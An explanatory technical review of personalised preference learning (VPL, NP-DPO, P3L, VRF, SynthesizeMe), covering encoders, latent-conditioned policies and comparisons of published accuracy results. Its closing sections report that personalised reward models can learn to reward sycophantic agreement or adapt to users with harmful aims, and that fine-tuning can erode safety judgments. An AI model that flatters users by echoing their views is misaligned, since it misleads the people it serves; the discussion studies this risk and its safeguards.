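After inferring a latent, z, from a user's answers, a system has to use it to choose actions. The rule for choosing actions is called a policy. A robot's policy maps the current state to a movement, and a chatbot's policy is the language model that writes its responses. Training a separate policy for every user would be slow, so Poddar and colleagues train one latent-conditioned policy, which takes z as an extra input and acts differently for different users.

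### From stored trajectories to a policy

VPL's policy learns from stored trajectories, which are recorded sequences of states and actions without rewards. The procedure has five steps:

1. For each trajectory, draw a latent z from the prior.
2. Give every state in the trajectory its reward under that z. In one variant, each step earns the reward of the state it leads to.
3. Store z with each step.
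4. Train one policy on all the steps, with the state and z as inputs.
5. For a new user, run the encoder on the user's labelled comparisons, draw z from its output, and run the policy with that z.

The same set of trajectories can be used for every user because the environment's dynamics are the same for all of them. A trajectory that ends at the red goal counts as a success under one latent and a failure under another, and the policy can learn from either label. In step 2, the VPL-SPO version uses win probabilities as rewards to keep the reward scale similar across latents.

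Step 4 uses implicit Q-learning (IQL), an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, which learns from stored data without trying new actions. Offline algorithms tend to overrate actions missing from the data. IQL avoids this by evaluating only recorded actions. It learns Q(s, a, z), the long-run reward after taking action a in state s, and V(s, z), the value of the better recorded actions in that state. When fitting V, Poddar and colleagues weight errors nine times as heavily where Q is above V as where it is below. If half the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and half are worth 1, V settles at 0.9 instead of the average, 0.5.

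The policy then learns to imitate the recorded actions, each with the weight

exp(10 × (Q(s, a, z) − V(s, z)))

An action that is 0.1 better than V gets a weight of 2.7, and one that is 0.1 worse gets 0.37. If another latent's rewards were ten times as large, the same two actions would get weights of about 22,000 and 0.00005. Implementations usually cap the weight, but this is one way unequal reward scales can distort a shared policy.

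### Latents that no real user has

The policy trains on latents from the prior, but at deployment it receives latents from the encoder. The two distributions match only if the encoder's distribution, averaged over all users, equals the prior. The KL term encourages this, but a single normal prior cannot match a population that forms separate clusters.

In the earlier example of a learned prior, the encoder placed one user at +2 and another at −2, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the best normal prior had a standard deviation of 2.06. About 95% of the encoder's draws for a user fall within 1 of that user's mean, but only 48% of the prior's draws fall that close to either mean. Another 37% fall between −1 and +1, in the gap between the two users. The reward model has hardly trained on latents in this gap, so its rewards there are extrapolations. When the policy is trained on latents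 drawn from the prior, more than a third of its training goes towards maximising these extrapolated rewards.

The mismatch can be much worse when the latent has many dimensions, because VPL's prior treats them as independent. Suppose the encoder places one user at +2 in all of eight dimensions and the other at −2. Only about one in 128 draws from the prior has the same sign in every dimension. With 32 dimensions, the largest latent in VPL's control experiments, it is about one in two billion. The example is extreme, since the KL term penalises an encoder for repeating the same information in several dimensions.

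Small groups can be almost entirely missing from the policy's training data. Suppose 98% of users have latents around 0 and 2% have latents around +4, again with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best normal prior has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.75, and only about one in 20,000 draws from it is above 3. VPL's dataset for the robot arm has 5,000 trajectories, so the policy would probably never train on a latent from the small group and could fail those users even if the reward model described them perfectly.

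A simple alternative is to pick a training user, encode one of that user's contexts, and draw z from the resulting distribution. The latents in training then have the same distribution as those in use, provided that new users resemble the training users. This takes one encoder pass per trajectory. A group that makes up 2% of users would get about 100 of the 5,000 trajectories, and the developers could pick its members more often if that is too few. Drawing a new latent each time a trajectory comes up in training would also help, because each trajectory would then be paired with latents from many users.

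The drawback is that the policy would see few latents between the known groups, where a new user with intermediate tastes might fall. Training on a mix of latents from encoded users and draws from the prior would cover both cases. Poddar and colleagues sampled only from the prior and did not compare that choice with these options. In their control tasks, the prior was learned and the KL weight repeatedly rose to 1, which probably kept the mismatch between the prior and the encoder's outputs moderate. Their UF-P models had a KL weight of zero, so nothing tied the encoder's outputs to the prior, and a policy trained on draws from the prior might be useless for real users.

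### VPL's control experiments

Poddar and colleagues tested VPL on four simulated tasks, but only two of them involved training a policy:

| Task | Simulated users | What the robot decides | Policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | want one of two goals, or one of ten | a force at every time step | IQL |
| Box placement | want a box in one of two places | an arm position at every time step | IQL |
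| Household rearrangement | 5 or 100 users who rank five places for a bowl | one of the five places | none |
| Tidying | sort kitchen objects by material or by function | a place for one object | none |

In the maze, the robot does not observe the goal and has to infer it from the user's comparisons. Each comparison is between two single states, and the user prefers the one with the shorter path to their goal. With two goals, VPL succeeded about as often as an oracle policy with access to the user's true reward. With ten goals, VPL reached the users' individual goals more often than DPL, whose policy went to the same goal for everyone. The paper reports the success rates only in charts.

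These simulated users make learning easier than many real ones would. Because they judge every state by its distance from the goal, the reward can guide the robot at each step. A user who cared only about whether the robot arrived would give it much less guidance.

In the box task, VPL put the box where the user wanted it, while policies trained on shared rewards chose a place without regard to the user. The training data came from a motion planner that carried the box to one of two places at random. Every stored trajectory therefore led to a place that some user wanted, and the policy mainly had to learn which trajectories to imitate for each latent.

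The household tasks are one-step choices. The robot scores the available places with the reward model, picks the highest-scoring one, and uses built-in routines to move and place the object. These tasks test the reward model but don't use a policy that a mismatch between the prior and the encoder could affect.

With 100 users, VPL still placed the bowl correctly much more often than the shared models. This is weaker evidence that VPL can handle a large, diverse population than the number of users suggests, because success depends only on which of five places each user likes best. Identifying that favourite takes 2.3 bits of information, compared with 6.9 bits to identify a user's full ranking from the 120 possible. On average, 20 of the 100 users share each favourite, so the task is closer to sorting users into five groups than to serving 100 different individuals.

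In VPL's language experiments, Poddar and colleagues measured only the reward model's accuracy and did not train a chatbot on its rewards. The evidence that a VPL policy can adapt to its user therefore comes from the maze and the box task, where the simulated users at test time had the same goals as those in training.

### Letting the context change a language model

Kobalczyk and colleagues go straight from comparisons to a personalised language model, without a separate reward model. Their method, NP-DPO, extends direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO builds on the drift penalty described earlier. With a penalty of weight λ, the best policy gives an answer a probability proportional to its probability under the original model, called the reference model, times exp(reward/λ). Solving for the reward gives

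r(answer) = λ log( π(answer) / π_ref(answer) ) + constant

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model, and the constant is the same for all answers to a prompt. The constant cancels in a comparison, so this implicit reward can go directly into the Bradley-Terry loss. Gradient descent then adjusts the language model itself.

NP-DPO makes π depend on the user's context. An encoder like NP-BTL's turns the context into a vector z. For the output o of each attention block in the language model, two learned linear maps then compute a scale γ(z) and a shift b(z):

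o′ = γ(z) × o + b(z)

SPL applies the same operation to the features in its reward model, but here it acts at every layer of the model that writes the answers. The scales and shifts need to be computed only once per user and take up no space in the prompt. Kobalczyk and colleagues used the small language model gemma-2b, with λ = 0.05 and up to six comparisons in each training context.

In NP-DPO, z always comes from a training user's real comparisons, so there is no prior that could produce unrealistic latents. Like NP-BTL, NP-DPO also trains on empty contexts.

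The experiment used UltraFeedback pairs on which users who prefer helpfulness and users who prefer honesty always disagree. An ordinary DPO model averaged 50% accuracy over the two types, as any model that ignores the user must. NP-DPO's accuracy rose for both types as the context grew.

This accuracy is a limited test of a chatbot. A pair counts as correct if training raised the preferred answer's probability, relative to the reference model, by a larger factor than the other answer's. Suppose the preferred answer's log-probability rises from −60 to −59 and the other's stays at −40. The pair counts as correct, but the model is still about 180 million times more likely to write the rejected answer. Kobalczyk and colleagues did not have anyone judge text the model wrote. They describe NP-DPO as able to generate a continuum of behaviours, but they trained only reward models in their experiments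 with users who mix helpfulness and honesty in varying proportions.

Kim and Kim describe a similar design for SPL, in which post-training teaches a language model to act differently under different latents. The latents come from users' own choices, as in the alternative to prior sampling described above. Kim and Kim contrast this design with keeping one policy and describing the user in the prompt, and suggest that a latent is useful when preferences are hard to summarise in words. The design also extends to DPO, where both the policy and the implicit reward take the latent as input. Outside language, they point to control work such as Ng and colleagues (2025), who adapt a latent in a diffusion planner, a model that generates trajectories by gradually removing noise.

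### Ranking sampled answers

A personalised reward model can also steer a chatbot without policy training. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt, the reward model scores each one using the user's latent, and the user sees the highest-scoring one. The latent comes straight from the encoder, so a mismatch with the prior does no harm here. The scale of the rewards does not matter either, because the method only compares scores for one user and one prompt.

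The method takes little work to set up but a lot of compute to run, since the chatbot must generate N answers for every reply. It can also only choose from the answers the chatbot writes. If 10% of the chatbot's answers would suit a user, eight samples include at least one of them 57% of the time, but this falls to 8% if only 1% would suit the user.

*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) offers some evidence that chatbots already write suitable answers without modification. It used an oracle that always picked the best of N candidates, and the picks were well personalised. General-purpose reward models recovered only a small part of the possible gain, so most of the room for improvement lay in choosing between candidates. The paper proposes a ranking network with about a million parameters that takes the generator's hidden states as input. This network matched personalised reward models,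 including VPL, without needing labelled comparisons from each user, but the paper tested it against them on only one of its nine datasets.

Lee and colleagues tested best-of-8 sampling with VRF on new PRISM users. GPT-5 mini wrote eight answers to each prompt, each in a different style, and VRF and the other methods each picked one. GPT-5.1 then read a profile of the user's background, preferences and values, and judged whether each method's pick suited the user better than a shared reward model's pick. VRF had the highest win rate in every group of users, including those with only three to five comparisons.

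One feature of the design favours VRF, and another makes its advantage hard to interpret. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the eight styles as descriptions of VRF's own shared reward functions, after reading the choices of the users closest to each function. The styles came from VRF's functions, so the candidates differed in exactly the ways VRF had learned to distinguish. The chart also shows win rates relative to the lowest one measured, so VRF could be clearly ahead in the chart while losing to the shared model more often than not. This would happen if, for example, the weakest method won 40% of its comparisons with the shared model and VRF won 48%.

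The judge was also a language model reading a profile, and the real users did not rate the answers. The result is consistent with VRF's small lead in predicting PRISM users' choices, but it is weak evidence that people would prefer the chatbot's replies.

### A fresh policy for each user

For control tasks, Kalra and colleagues' Preference-PCA Pluralistic Learning (P3L) instead infers a reward for each new user and then trains a new policy on it. One version of P3L can learn from anonymous comparisons, which VPL cannot use because it requires the comparisons to be grouped by person.

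P3L first trains a network to turn a whole trajectory τ into a vector φ(τ) by reconstructing hidden parts of trajectories. A further training stage then produces a single summary vector. Without annotator identities, this stage moves the vectors of two partly hidden copies of the same trajectory closer together and the vector of a different trajectory farther away. If annotator identities are available, it can instead use two trajectories that the same annotator preferred and a third that another annotator preferred.

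For every comparison in the crowd's data, P3L computes the difference d = φ(winner) − φ(loser). Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the few directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction w defines a shared reward function that scores a trajectory τ by w · φ(τ). P3L also keeps the opposite direction, −w, since one user may want what another wants to avoid.

A new user answers some queries, and each direction gets a weight

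kᵢ ∝ exp( average of log σ(wᵢ · d) over the user's answers )

The user's reward is the weighted sum of the directions' scores. Suppose one direction assigns probability 0.9 to each of a user's answers and its opposite assigns 0.1. P3L averages these probabilities, so the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 whether the user has answered one query or sixty. More answers make the average less noisy but do not push the weights toward 0 and 1. Bayes' rule would multiply the probabilities, giving the first direction a weight of 0.988 after two answers.

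The crowd's preferences have little influence on the anonymous version. Reversing a label changes d to −d, but PCA uses the products of d's components, which stay the same. Labels can affect the directions only through the average difference, which PCA subtracts and which is close to zero when users are evenly split. The anonymous version's trajectory network does not use the labels. The method therefore learns in advance mostly how trajectories differ, and nearly all its information about preferences comes from the new user's answers.

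Kalra and colleagues tested P3L on simulated users who each care about a single objective. On a highway, for example, one wants speed, one wants the right-hand lane, and one wants to avoid collisions. In the reacher task, a robot arm has four possible targets. The number of queries for a new user was 60 in the reacher task and ranged from 15 to 250 in the others. Sixty is a large number for a population of four types, which two error-free answers could in principle tell apart. The table gives accuracy on new comparisons:

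| Task | User types | Queries per new user | Shared reward | VPL | P3L with identities | P3L, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 3 | 30 | 70.2% | 66.7% | 84.9% | 78.7% |
| Reacher | 4 | 60 | 54.7% | 52.0% | 93.0% | 93.5% |
| Humanoid | 5 | 250 | 76.3% | 74.9% | 88.3% | 77.9% |
| Kitchen, 2 tasks | 2 | 15 | 50.0% | 50.4% | 100.0% | 90.4% |
| Kitchen, 3 tasks | 3 | 90 | 53.2% | 51.4% | 84.1% | 82.7% |
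| Kitchen, 4 tasks | 4 | 180 | 55.3% | 51.7% | 78.4% | 72.2% |

P3L was more accurate than VPL everywhere, but VPL never did meaningfully better than the shared reward, so it did not personalise in these experiments. The results therefore compare P3L with a VPL that had failed to train properly. On the humanoid, after larger contexts led to NaN failures, Kalra and colleagues gave VPL's encoder one comparison at a time, which is not enough to distinguish five types of user. The whole trajectories compared here are also much harder to encode than the single states compared in VPL's own control experiments.

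On the reacher task, VPL stayed far behind P3L even when its context grew to 600 comparisons. Kalra and colleagues had to train a new VPL model for each context size because the encoder they used accepts only a fixed number of comparisons. P3L reached about 90% with few queries and improved little with more, as one would expect from its averaging formula.

The policies trained on these rewards show a less consistent advantage. The first three rows give the average total reward per episode, and the kitchen rows give the share of episodes in which the robot completed the user's task:

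| Task | Shared reward | VPL, offline | VPL, online | P3L with identities | P3L, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 4.3 | 8.4 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 5.1 |
| Reacher | 16.7 | 16.1 | 20.4 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| Humanoid | −48.4 | −51.3 | −46.2 | −10.5 | −38.8 |
| Kitchen, 2 tasks | 27% | 36% | not run | 83% | 33% |
| Kitchen, 3 tasks | 18% | 13% | not run | 80% | 24% |
| Kitchen, 4 tasks | 0% | 10% | not run | 66% | 5% |

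All the kitchen policies used IQL, so those rows allow a fairly direct comparison of the rewards. With identities, P3L did far better than VPL. Without them, P3L predicted 90% of comparisons correctly in the two-task kitchen, but its policy completed the user's task only 33% of the time, slightly less often than VPL's policy, even though VPL's predictions were no better than chance. In the four-task kitchen, P3L without identities had 72% accuracy and a 5% success rate. A reward that ranks stored trajectories well can still train a poor policy, because the policy has to find good behaviour one step at a time.

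On the highway task, VPL's offline policy had the highest average score. Kalra and colleagues attribute this to the offline algorithm, because a policy trained online on the same VPL reward scored only 4.4. They did not run the offline algorithm with the other rewards there, so it is unclear which reward is best.

The highway average also does not show that personalisation made the outcome worse for the most cautious user, who wants to avoid collisions and loses 1 point for each one. For this user, the policy trained on the shared reward averaged −6.3, while P3L averaged −11.0 with identities and −20.5 without. Kalra and colleagues suggest that the stored data contained too little variety in this kind of driving.

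They also left one type of user out of training and then gave that user 30 queries. On the reacher, P3L averaged 100% accuracy with identities and 94% without, compared with 42% for VPL. On the highway, P3L averaged 81% with identities and 78% without, compared with 43% for VPL. The success of the version without identities on unfamiliar types makes sense if its directions depend mainly on how trajectories differ. It can then represent a user who wants the left-hand target as long as some trajectories go left, even if no user in training preferred them.

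P3L's reward models trained 29 to 2,500 times faster than VPL's. On the humanoid, training took 7 to 14 seconds instead of five hours. These times exclude policy training, which P3L has to repeat for every new user. In the reacher task, that takes 7 million simulated time steps per person, whereas a latent-conditioned policy needs only a pass through the encoder for each new user.

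## Accuracy on new users and against simpler methods

The complexity of a variational reward model is justified only if it predicts people's choices better than both a shared reward model and simpler personalisation methods. VPL did so in its original experiments, where users disagreed about most of the pairs that mattered. When other groups tested it on data with more agreement, the gain mostly disappeared. VRF did better in tests by its own developers.

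### VPL's original results

Poddar and colleagues compared VPL with a shared Bradley-Terry model and with DPL, which predicts a spread of rewards but takes no input about the user. The GPT-2 figures are averages over three training runs, and the Llama 2 figures come from one run.

| Test set | Language model | Shared Bradley-Terry | DPL | VPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets, dog-or-cat pairs only | GPT-2 | 63.3% | 70.6% | 100% |
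| Pets, all pairs | GPT-2 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 100% |
| UF-P-2 | GPT-2 | 49.8% | 49.6% | 74.8% |
| UF-P-2 | Llama 2 | 47.2% | 49.5% | 76.4% |
| UF-P-4 | GPT-2 | 53.5% | 52.9% | 61.5% |

The 25-point gain on UF-P-2 is over a model that ignores the user, which must score about 50% because the two types disagree on every pair. A better comparison is the accuracy a reward model can reach when it has only one type to learn. On UF-P-4's honesty users alone, VPL and a shared model both reached about 77%. If that figure is typical, VPL achieved nearly all of the possible gain on UF-P-2 but only about a third of it on UF-P-4.

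In the two Pets rows, VPL leads the shared model by 37 points on dog-or-cat pairs but by only 5 points over all pairs. The overall gain is smaller because the types disagree about only one of the six possible pairs of animals, and the shared model already predicts the other five well.

Every simulated test user had a preference type that was in the encoder's training data, so these experiments did not test the method on new types.

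### Two datasets named UF-P-2

VPL and a shared model both reached about 62% accuracy on Kim and Kim's version of UF-P-2. The main reason is almost certainly that this version includes pairs on which the types agree, although Kim and Kim do not describe their filtering.

The dataset sizes in their appendix are good evidence that they kept the pairs on which the types agree. Counting training and evaluation samples together, their UF-P-2 has 61,678 samples for two types and their UF-P-4 has 123,356 for four, which is exactly 30,839 per type in both. Removing the pairs on which the types agree would normally leave a different number per type in each dataset, as it did for Poddar and colleagues, who kept about 4,000 pairs per type in UF-P-2 and 7,500 in UF-P-4.

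If both groups started from the same pool of pairs, the two types disagree on roughly 4,000 of the 30,839 pairs, or 13%. That changes the task in three ways:

- **Possible gain.** Suppose a model that knows the user's type gets 75% of the disputed pairs right instead of 50%. It gains 25 points when every pair is disputed, but only about 3 points when 13% are.
- **Contexts.** Eight random pairs include no disputed pair 33% of the time, and the encoder then learns nothing about the type. This lowers the possible gain to about 2 points.
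- **Training signal.** Only about 9% of training examples would have a disputed pair in both the context and the target, compared with all of them in Poddar and colleagues' version. The other examples cannot teach the encoder to tell the types apart.

The other differences matter less and could not explain the shared model's 62%. Kim and Kim used newer Llama models and a small positive KL weight instead of zero. Their contexts were much like those in the Llama 2 experiment.

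The filtering therefore explains why a gain of 25 points could shrink to two or three, but it does not fully explain VPL's result. VPL gained only 0.1 points over the shared model, while SPL gained about 1 point on the same data. The weak training signal may have made it harder for VPL's encoder to learn anything useful.

### VPL against other ways to personalise

Dong and colleagues ran an independent comparison using Llama 2 as the base model. They kept VPL's published settings but tuned the number of passes through the training data. Besides PersonalLLM and TL;DR, they used P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset by Jang and colleagues (2023) in which users have opposite preferences about expertise, informativeness and style.

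The methods they compared with VPL included three other personalised ones. The simplest trains a separate reward model for each user. The personalised reward model (PRM) of Li and colleagues (2024) learns one vector per user directly by gradient descent and attaches it to the input of a shared model. Part of PRM's loss uses a generic user's vector, so the model also learns what users have in common. Group preference optimisation (GPO), by Zhao and colleagues (2023), trains a small transformer to predict a user's choices in new comparisons from embeddings of their past ones. GPO is closely related to NP-BTL because it needs no fitting for a new user.

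The table shows average accuracy over users in the training data, for the largest training set of each kind. The last row shows the share of pairs on which at least 30% of users disagree with the majority.

| Method | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| VPL | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| GPO | 51% | 81% | 59% |
| One reward model per user | 80% | 86% | 62% |
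| PRM | 86% | 88% | 68% |
| Pairs with strong disagreement | 98% | 16% | 27% |

VPL beat the shared model only on P-SOUPS, where users disagree about almost everything. Together with the results on the two versions of UF-P-2, this suggests that VPL learns about users when they disagree on nearly every training pair, but not when they agree on most pairs. The studies differ in too many ways to prove this, but we would expect it if a weak early training signal leads to collapse.

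On PersonalLLM, VPL gained nothing while PRM gained 14 points, so a lack of disagreement to learn from does not fully explain VPL's result. Both methods give the reward model a vector for each user, but PRM learns the vector directly and VPL infers it with an encoder. This suggests that the encoder is VPL's weak component. The comparison does not isolate the encoder, however, because PRM also feeds the vector into the language model's input, whereas VPL attaches it to the finished embedding.

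Oddly, VPL's accuracy matches the shared model's to two decimal places for each of the eight PersonalLLM users. Complete collapse would make the two models nearly equivalent, but separately trained models would normally differ slightly for at least one user. A copying error is also possible.

One of those eight users disagrees with the majority on two-thirds of the pairs. VPL and the shared model both predicted only 35% of this user's choices correctly. PRM reached 57%, a separate reward model 71% and GPO 81%. A method can therefore have respectable average accuracy and still predict poorly for the user who most needs personalisation.

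Separate reward models look strong in these results partly because there were few users and many comparisons. Even with the smallest training sets (1,000 comparisons), they beat VPL by 17 points on P-SOUPS and 6 on PersonalLLM, but VPL was 4 points better on TL;DR. PRM and separate models also cannot be used for a new user until someone trains a vector or a model for that user.

Dong and colleagues tested new users separately, on PersonalLLM:

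| Method | 30 comparisons | 100 comparisons | 300 comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reward model | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Reward model of the most similar training user | 73% | 74% | 75% |
| Shared model, fine-tuned on the new user | 71% | 73% | 72% |
| GPO | 83% | 85% | 85% |

A separate reward model trained on the full data reached 85%, and GPO came close with 30 comparisons. Fine-tuning the shared model on the new user's data made it slightly worse. These results are good evidence for amortised inference in general, but they don't show how well VPL works, because Dong and colleagues did not test it.

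### New users in VRF's experiments

Lee and colleagues tested VPL on new users, using Qwen3-0.6B for every trained method and averaging over five runs. They compared VRF with VPL and with three methods that fit weights for each new user: PAL, LoRe and PReF. LoRe, by Bose and colleagues (2025), learns a set of shared reward functions and fits each user's weights on them. PReF is the method from *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*.

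The table gives accuracy on new users, who supplied about nine comparisons each on PersonalLLM and PRISM and 50 on TL;DR:

| Method | PersonalLLM, most diverse | PersonalLLM, least diverse | TL;DR | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared Bradley-Terry | 90.5% | 94.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| VPL | 86.9% | 91.5% | 56.7% | 58.8% |
| PAL | 89.3% | 92.8% | 60.6% | 60.8% |
| LoRe | 88.6% | 92.5% | 61.0% | 59.7% |
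| VRF | 95.1% | 96.4% | 62.4% | 61.6% |

VPL was less accurate than the shared model on every dataset. Several explanations are possible, and the results help to separate them.

Collapse cannot fully explain why VPL scored lower than the shared model, because a collapsed VPL should match it. Poor generalisation to new users doesn't explain this either, because VPL also scored lower on users from the training data, by 3.9 points on the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, 2.8 on TL;DR and 0.4 on PRISM.

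A lack of real disagreement among users can't explain the losses on PersonalLLM, because VRF gained up to 4.6 points over the shared model there. It may well limit what any method can gain on TL;DR and PRISM, where VRF's gains were 2.0 and 1.4 points.

On PersonalLLM, VPL trailed the shared model by about the same amount however much the users disagreed. The gap was 3.6, 3.6 and 3.1 points from the most to the least diverse version, while VRF's lead fell from 4.6 to 3.7 to 1.8. VPL therefore seems to have lost a roughly fixed amount of basic accuracy, perhaps because its reward model learned the users' common preferences less well.

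Weak tuning could have this effect. Lee and colleagues searched a grid of 240 combinations of settings for VRF, but tuned the other methods according to their original protocols. VPL's protocol was designed for other language models and for LoRA, whereas Lee and colleagues trained all the weights of a much smaller model. All four competing methods also did worse than the shared model on new PersonalLLM users, which is surprising on a dataset with so much to gain from personalisation. When VPL failed to personalise in the experiments by Poddar, Dong, and Kim and Kim, it roughly matched the shared model.

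None of this proves that better tuning would fix VPL. A useful control would be to train VPL's reward model with the latent fixed at zero. If accuracy stayed below the shared model's, the problem would be the reward model or its training settings; otherwise, it would be the noisy latent.

VRF's lead on PRISM also depends on how it is trained. In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues trained VRF with LoRA on language models of different sizes. With the 0.6-billion-parameter model, accuracy on new PRISM users was 60.6%, a point lower than when they trained all the weights and only 0.4 points above the shared model in the table. With an 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 61.2%, but training took 5.5 times as long. A larger model therefore helps little, possibly because real people's choices are noisy and nine comparisons reveal only part of their tastes.

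### One pass through an encoder or a fit for each user

VRF's results don't establish that an encoder is better than fitting weights for each user. VPL also uses an encoder, and it was less accurate than PAL and LoRe on all three datasets. VRF also differs from the other methods in its prior, loss and reward functions. A fair test would keep VRF's trained reward functions and compare using the encoder with using gradient descent to set a new user's weights on them, but Lee and colleagues do not report one.

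Fitting can work poorly with little data, as PReF shows. On the most diverse version of PersonalLLM, its accuracy was 94.4% for users in the training data, close to VRF's 95.6%, but only 81.1% for new users. The reward functions were evidently good enough, so the drop must come mostly from estimating the weights with nine comparisons per new user, instead of the 45 per training user. VRF's accuracy fell by only 0.5 points between the same two groups.

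The test put PReF at a disadvantage, however. PReF normally chooses each question based on the user's earlier answers, but here it had to use comparisons it hadn't chosen. It also needs training data in which many users label the same pairs. It arranges these labels in a table, with a row for each user and a column for each pair, and uses singular value decomposition to find a few patterns that account for most of the table. It then uses those patterns to set the initial weights and reward functions. Without a good starting point, training is unstable, because the model multiplies the weights by the functions and many combinations fit about equally well.

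PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so few of them judged the same pair, and a table of judgments by user and pair would be mostly empty. This may be why Lee and colleagues found PReF unstable and left it out of part of their PRISM analysis.

An encoder is faster than fitting weights. VPL took 0.2 milliseconds to infer a PRISM user's latent and VRF took 0.6 milliseconds to compute a user's weights, while the three methods that fit weights took 83 to 114 milliseconds. Lee and colleagues calculate that VRF would take under 10 minutes for a million users and PReF would take over 30 hours.

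This advantage matters less than it might seem from the ratio. The times exclude running the language model on the user's comparisons, which contain about 19 responses for a typical PRISM user. A tenth of a second per user is also short compared with the time a chatbot takes to write a reply, and 100 processors would cut PReF's 30 hours to about 20 minutes. Speed would matter more if the system had to update every user's weights after every message.

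Unlike the accuracy tests, one test by PReF's developers measured whether real people preferred personalised answers. They preferred GPT-4o answers personalised with PReF to the model's default answers 67% of the time. The default answers were not personalised, so this result does not show whether PReF is better than an encoder.

### Keeping the user in text

Instead of a vector, a system can store a written description of the user, or simply the user's past choices, and put it in a language model's prompt. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built such a system and compared it with VPL. SynthesizeMe works in three steps:

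1. A language model guesses which of two answers the user preferred and explains why. The system keeps the explanations that came with correct guesses. It repeats this ten times on random subsets of the user's comparisons, and selects the set of explanations that best predicts some held-out choices by the same user.
2. The language model turns these explanations into a short description of the user, called a persona.
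3. With the persona in the prompt, the system runs a similar search for the past comparisons that work best as examples.

A language model then judges new pairs using the persona and the examples. People can read the persona and use it with another language model, including one available only through a company's interface. A VPL latent is not human-readable and works only with the reward model it was trained with.

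With so few comparisons per user, the search can easily select a set of explanations that fits only by luck. If a user has three held-out choices and ten sets of explanations all predict no better than chance, the probability that at least one set predicts all three choices correctly is 74%.

Ryan and colleagues used conversations from PRISM and from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. They kept users with at least five comparisons, prompts that seemed to leave room for personal taste, and pairs on which five language-model judges often disagreed. All test users were new. The table gives accuracy with two sizes of Llama model:

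| Method | Chatbot Arena, 3B | Chatbot Arena, 8B | PRISM, 3B | PRISM, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, no user information | 54.2% | 53.7% | 51.7% | 52.8% |
| Judge with persona and examples | 54.8% | 61.6% | 52.1% | 55.2% |
| GPO | 53.9% | 56.7% | 55.3% | 56.5% |
| PAL | 60.6% | 56.7% | 56.8% | 54.2% |
| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |

On PRISM, VPL was the most accurate of these methods at both model sizes. Its margin of error was about 1.8 points, so it clearly beat the persona prompts but may not have beaten PAL with the smaller model. Unlike the judge, VPL had trained on other participants' choices, so part of its lead over the judge may come from tastes that PRISM's participants share.

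The Chatbot Arena results are too uncertain to rank the methods. The margins of error are 4 to 6 points, and the order changes with model size. An encoder also had very little to learn from, because the training set contained only 23 users.

Text prompts have more to gain than VPL from better language models. VPL's accuracy did not improve from the 3-billion to the 8-billion-parameter model. A 70-billion-parameter model prompted with a persona and examples reached 62.0% accuracy on Chatbot Arena and 57.0% on PRISM. Examples alone did slightly better on PRISM, at 57.8%. But when Dong and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter model each user's three most relevant past comparisons, its accuracy stayed near 50% on all three of their datasets. All these language models are old by current standards, so the comparison may understate how well text prompts work now.

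The two approaches can also be combined with training. Ryan and colleagues report their best results from a fine-tuned reward model that takes SynthesizeMe's prompts as input. They also describe few-shot preference optimisation (FSPO), by Singh and colleagues (2025), which trains a language model on data from many users to adapt to a new user from a few comparisons. FSPO includes a step that writes a persona, and its training on synthetic users carried over to real people.

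Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025), two of whom also wrote the VPL paper, use reinforcement learning to train a model that summarises users' preferences in text. Kim and Kim cite this work as evidence that it is hard to compress someone's written comparisons into one vector. They still see a role for vectors when preferences are hard to put into words. Such preferences seem more likely for a robot's movements than for a chatbot's style.

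SynthesizeMe needs many language-model calls to build a prompt, and the judge must then process that prompt for every new comparison. VPL instead needs a training set of many users, but afterwards its encoder handles a new user in one short pass.

### Effects on safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues warn that personalisation can reduce a reward model's performance on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. They started from a reward model that did well on RewardBench, a standard set of tests in which a reward model must prefer the better of two answers. They then fine-tuned it on users' preferences and tested it again:

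| Reward model | Safety, after P-SOUPS | Reasoning, after P-SOUPS | Safety, after PersonalLLM | Reasoning, after PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 92% | 84% | 92% | 84% |
| Shared | 70% | 58% | 83% | 75% |
| One per user | 82% | 77% | 88% | 83% |
| Shared, with the user's ID in the prompt | 70% | 54% | 83% | 75% |

The shared model, which treats all users alike, lost more than the separate models on both tests and both datasets, so the table does not support blaming personalisation for the losses. The model with user IDs lost as much or more, but its accuracy on P-SOUPS was only 50%, so it had not learned to personalise there. After training on TL;DR, the separate models lost nothing on either test.

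Fine-tuning itself is a more likely cause, since training on style preferences can overwrite what a reward model has learned about safety. Contradictory labels from pooled users may make this worse. Dong and colleagues report no safety or reasoning results for VPL. Because VPL trains one model on everyone's data, its losses in these areas could be closer to the shared model's than to those of the separate models.

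### Flattery and harmful preferences

Even a reward model that keeps its general abilities can learn the wrong thing from a particular user. Poddar and colleagues warn that a personalised system could become sycophantic or adapt to users with harmful aims. If a user consistently picks answers that agree with them, an accurate reward model will reward agreement.

They suggest several safeguards. A developer could list topics on which the system must not personalise. The system could refuse to answer when it is still uncertain about the user. It could also treat latents that are improbable under the prior as a sign of unusual behaviour.

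Rare preferences are not necessarily harmful, so the check in the last idea would also flag harmless minorities, such as the PersonalLLM user who usually disagrees with the majority. The check also works only if the latents follow the prior, and training does not ensure this when the KL weight is zero, as in VPL's UF-P experiments. Similarly, refusing when uncertain works only if the width of the encoder's distribution is meaningful.

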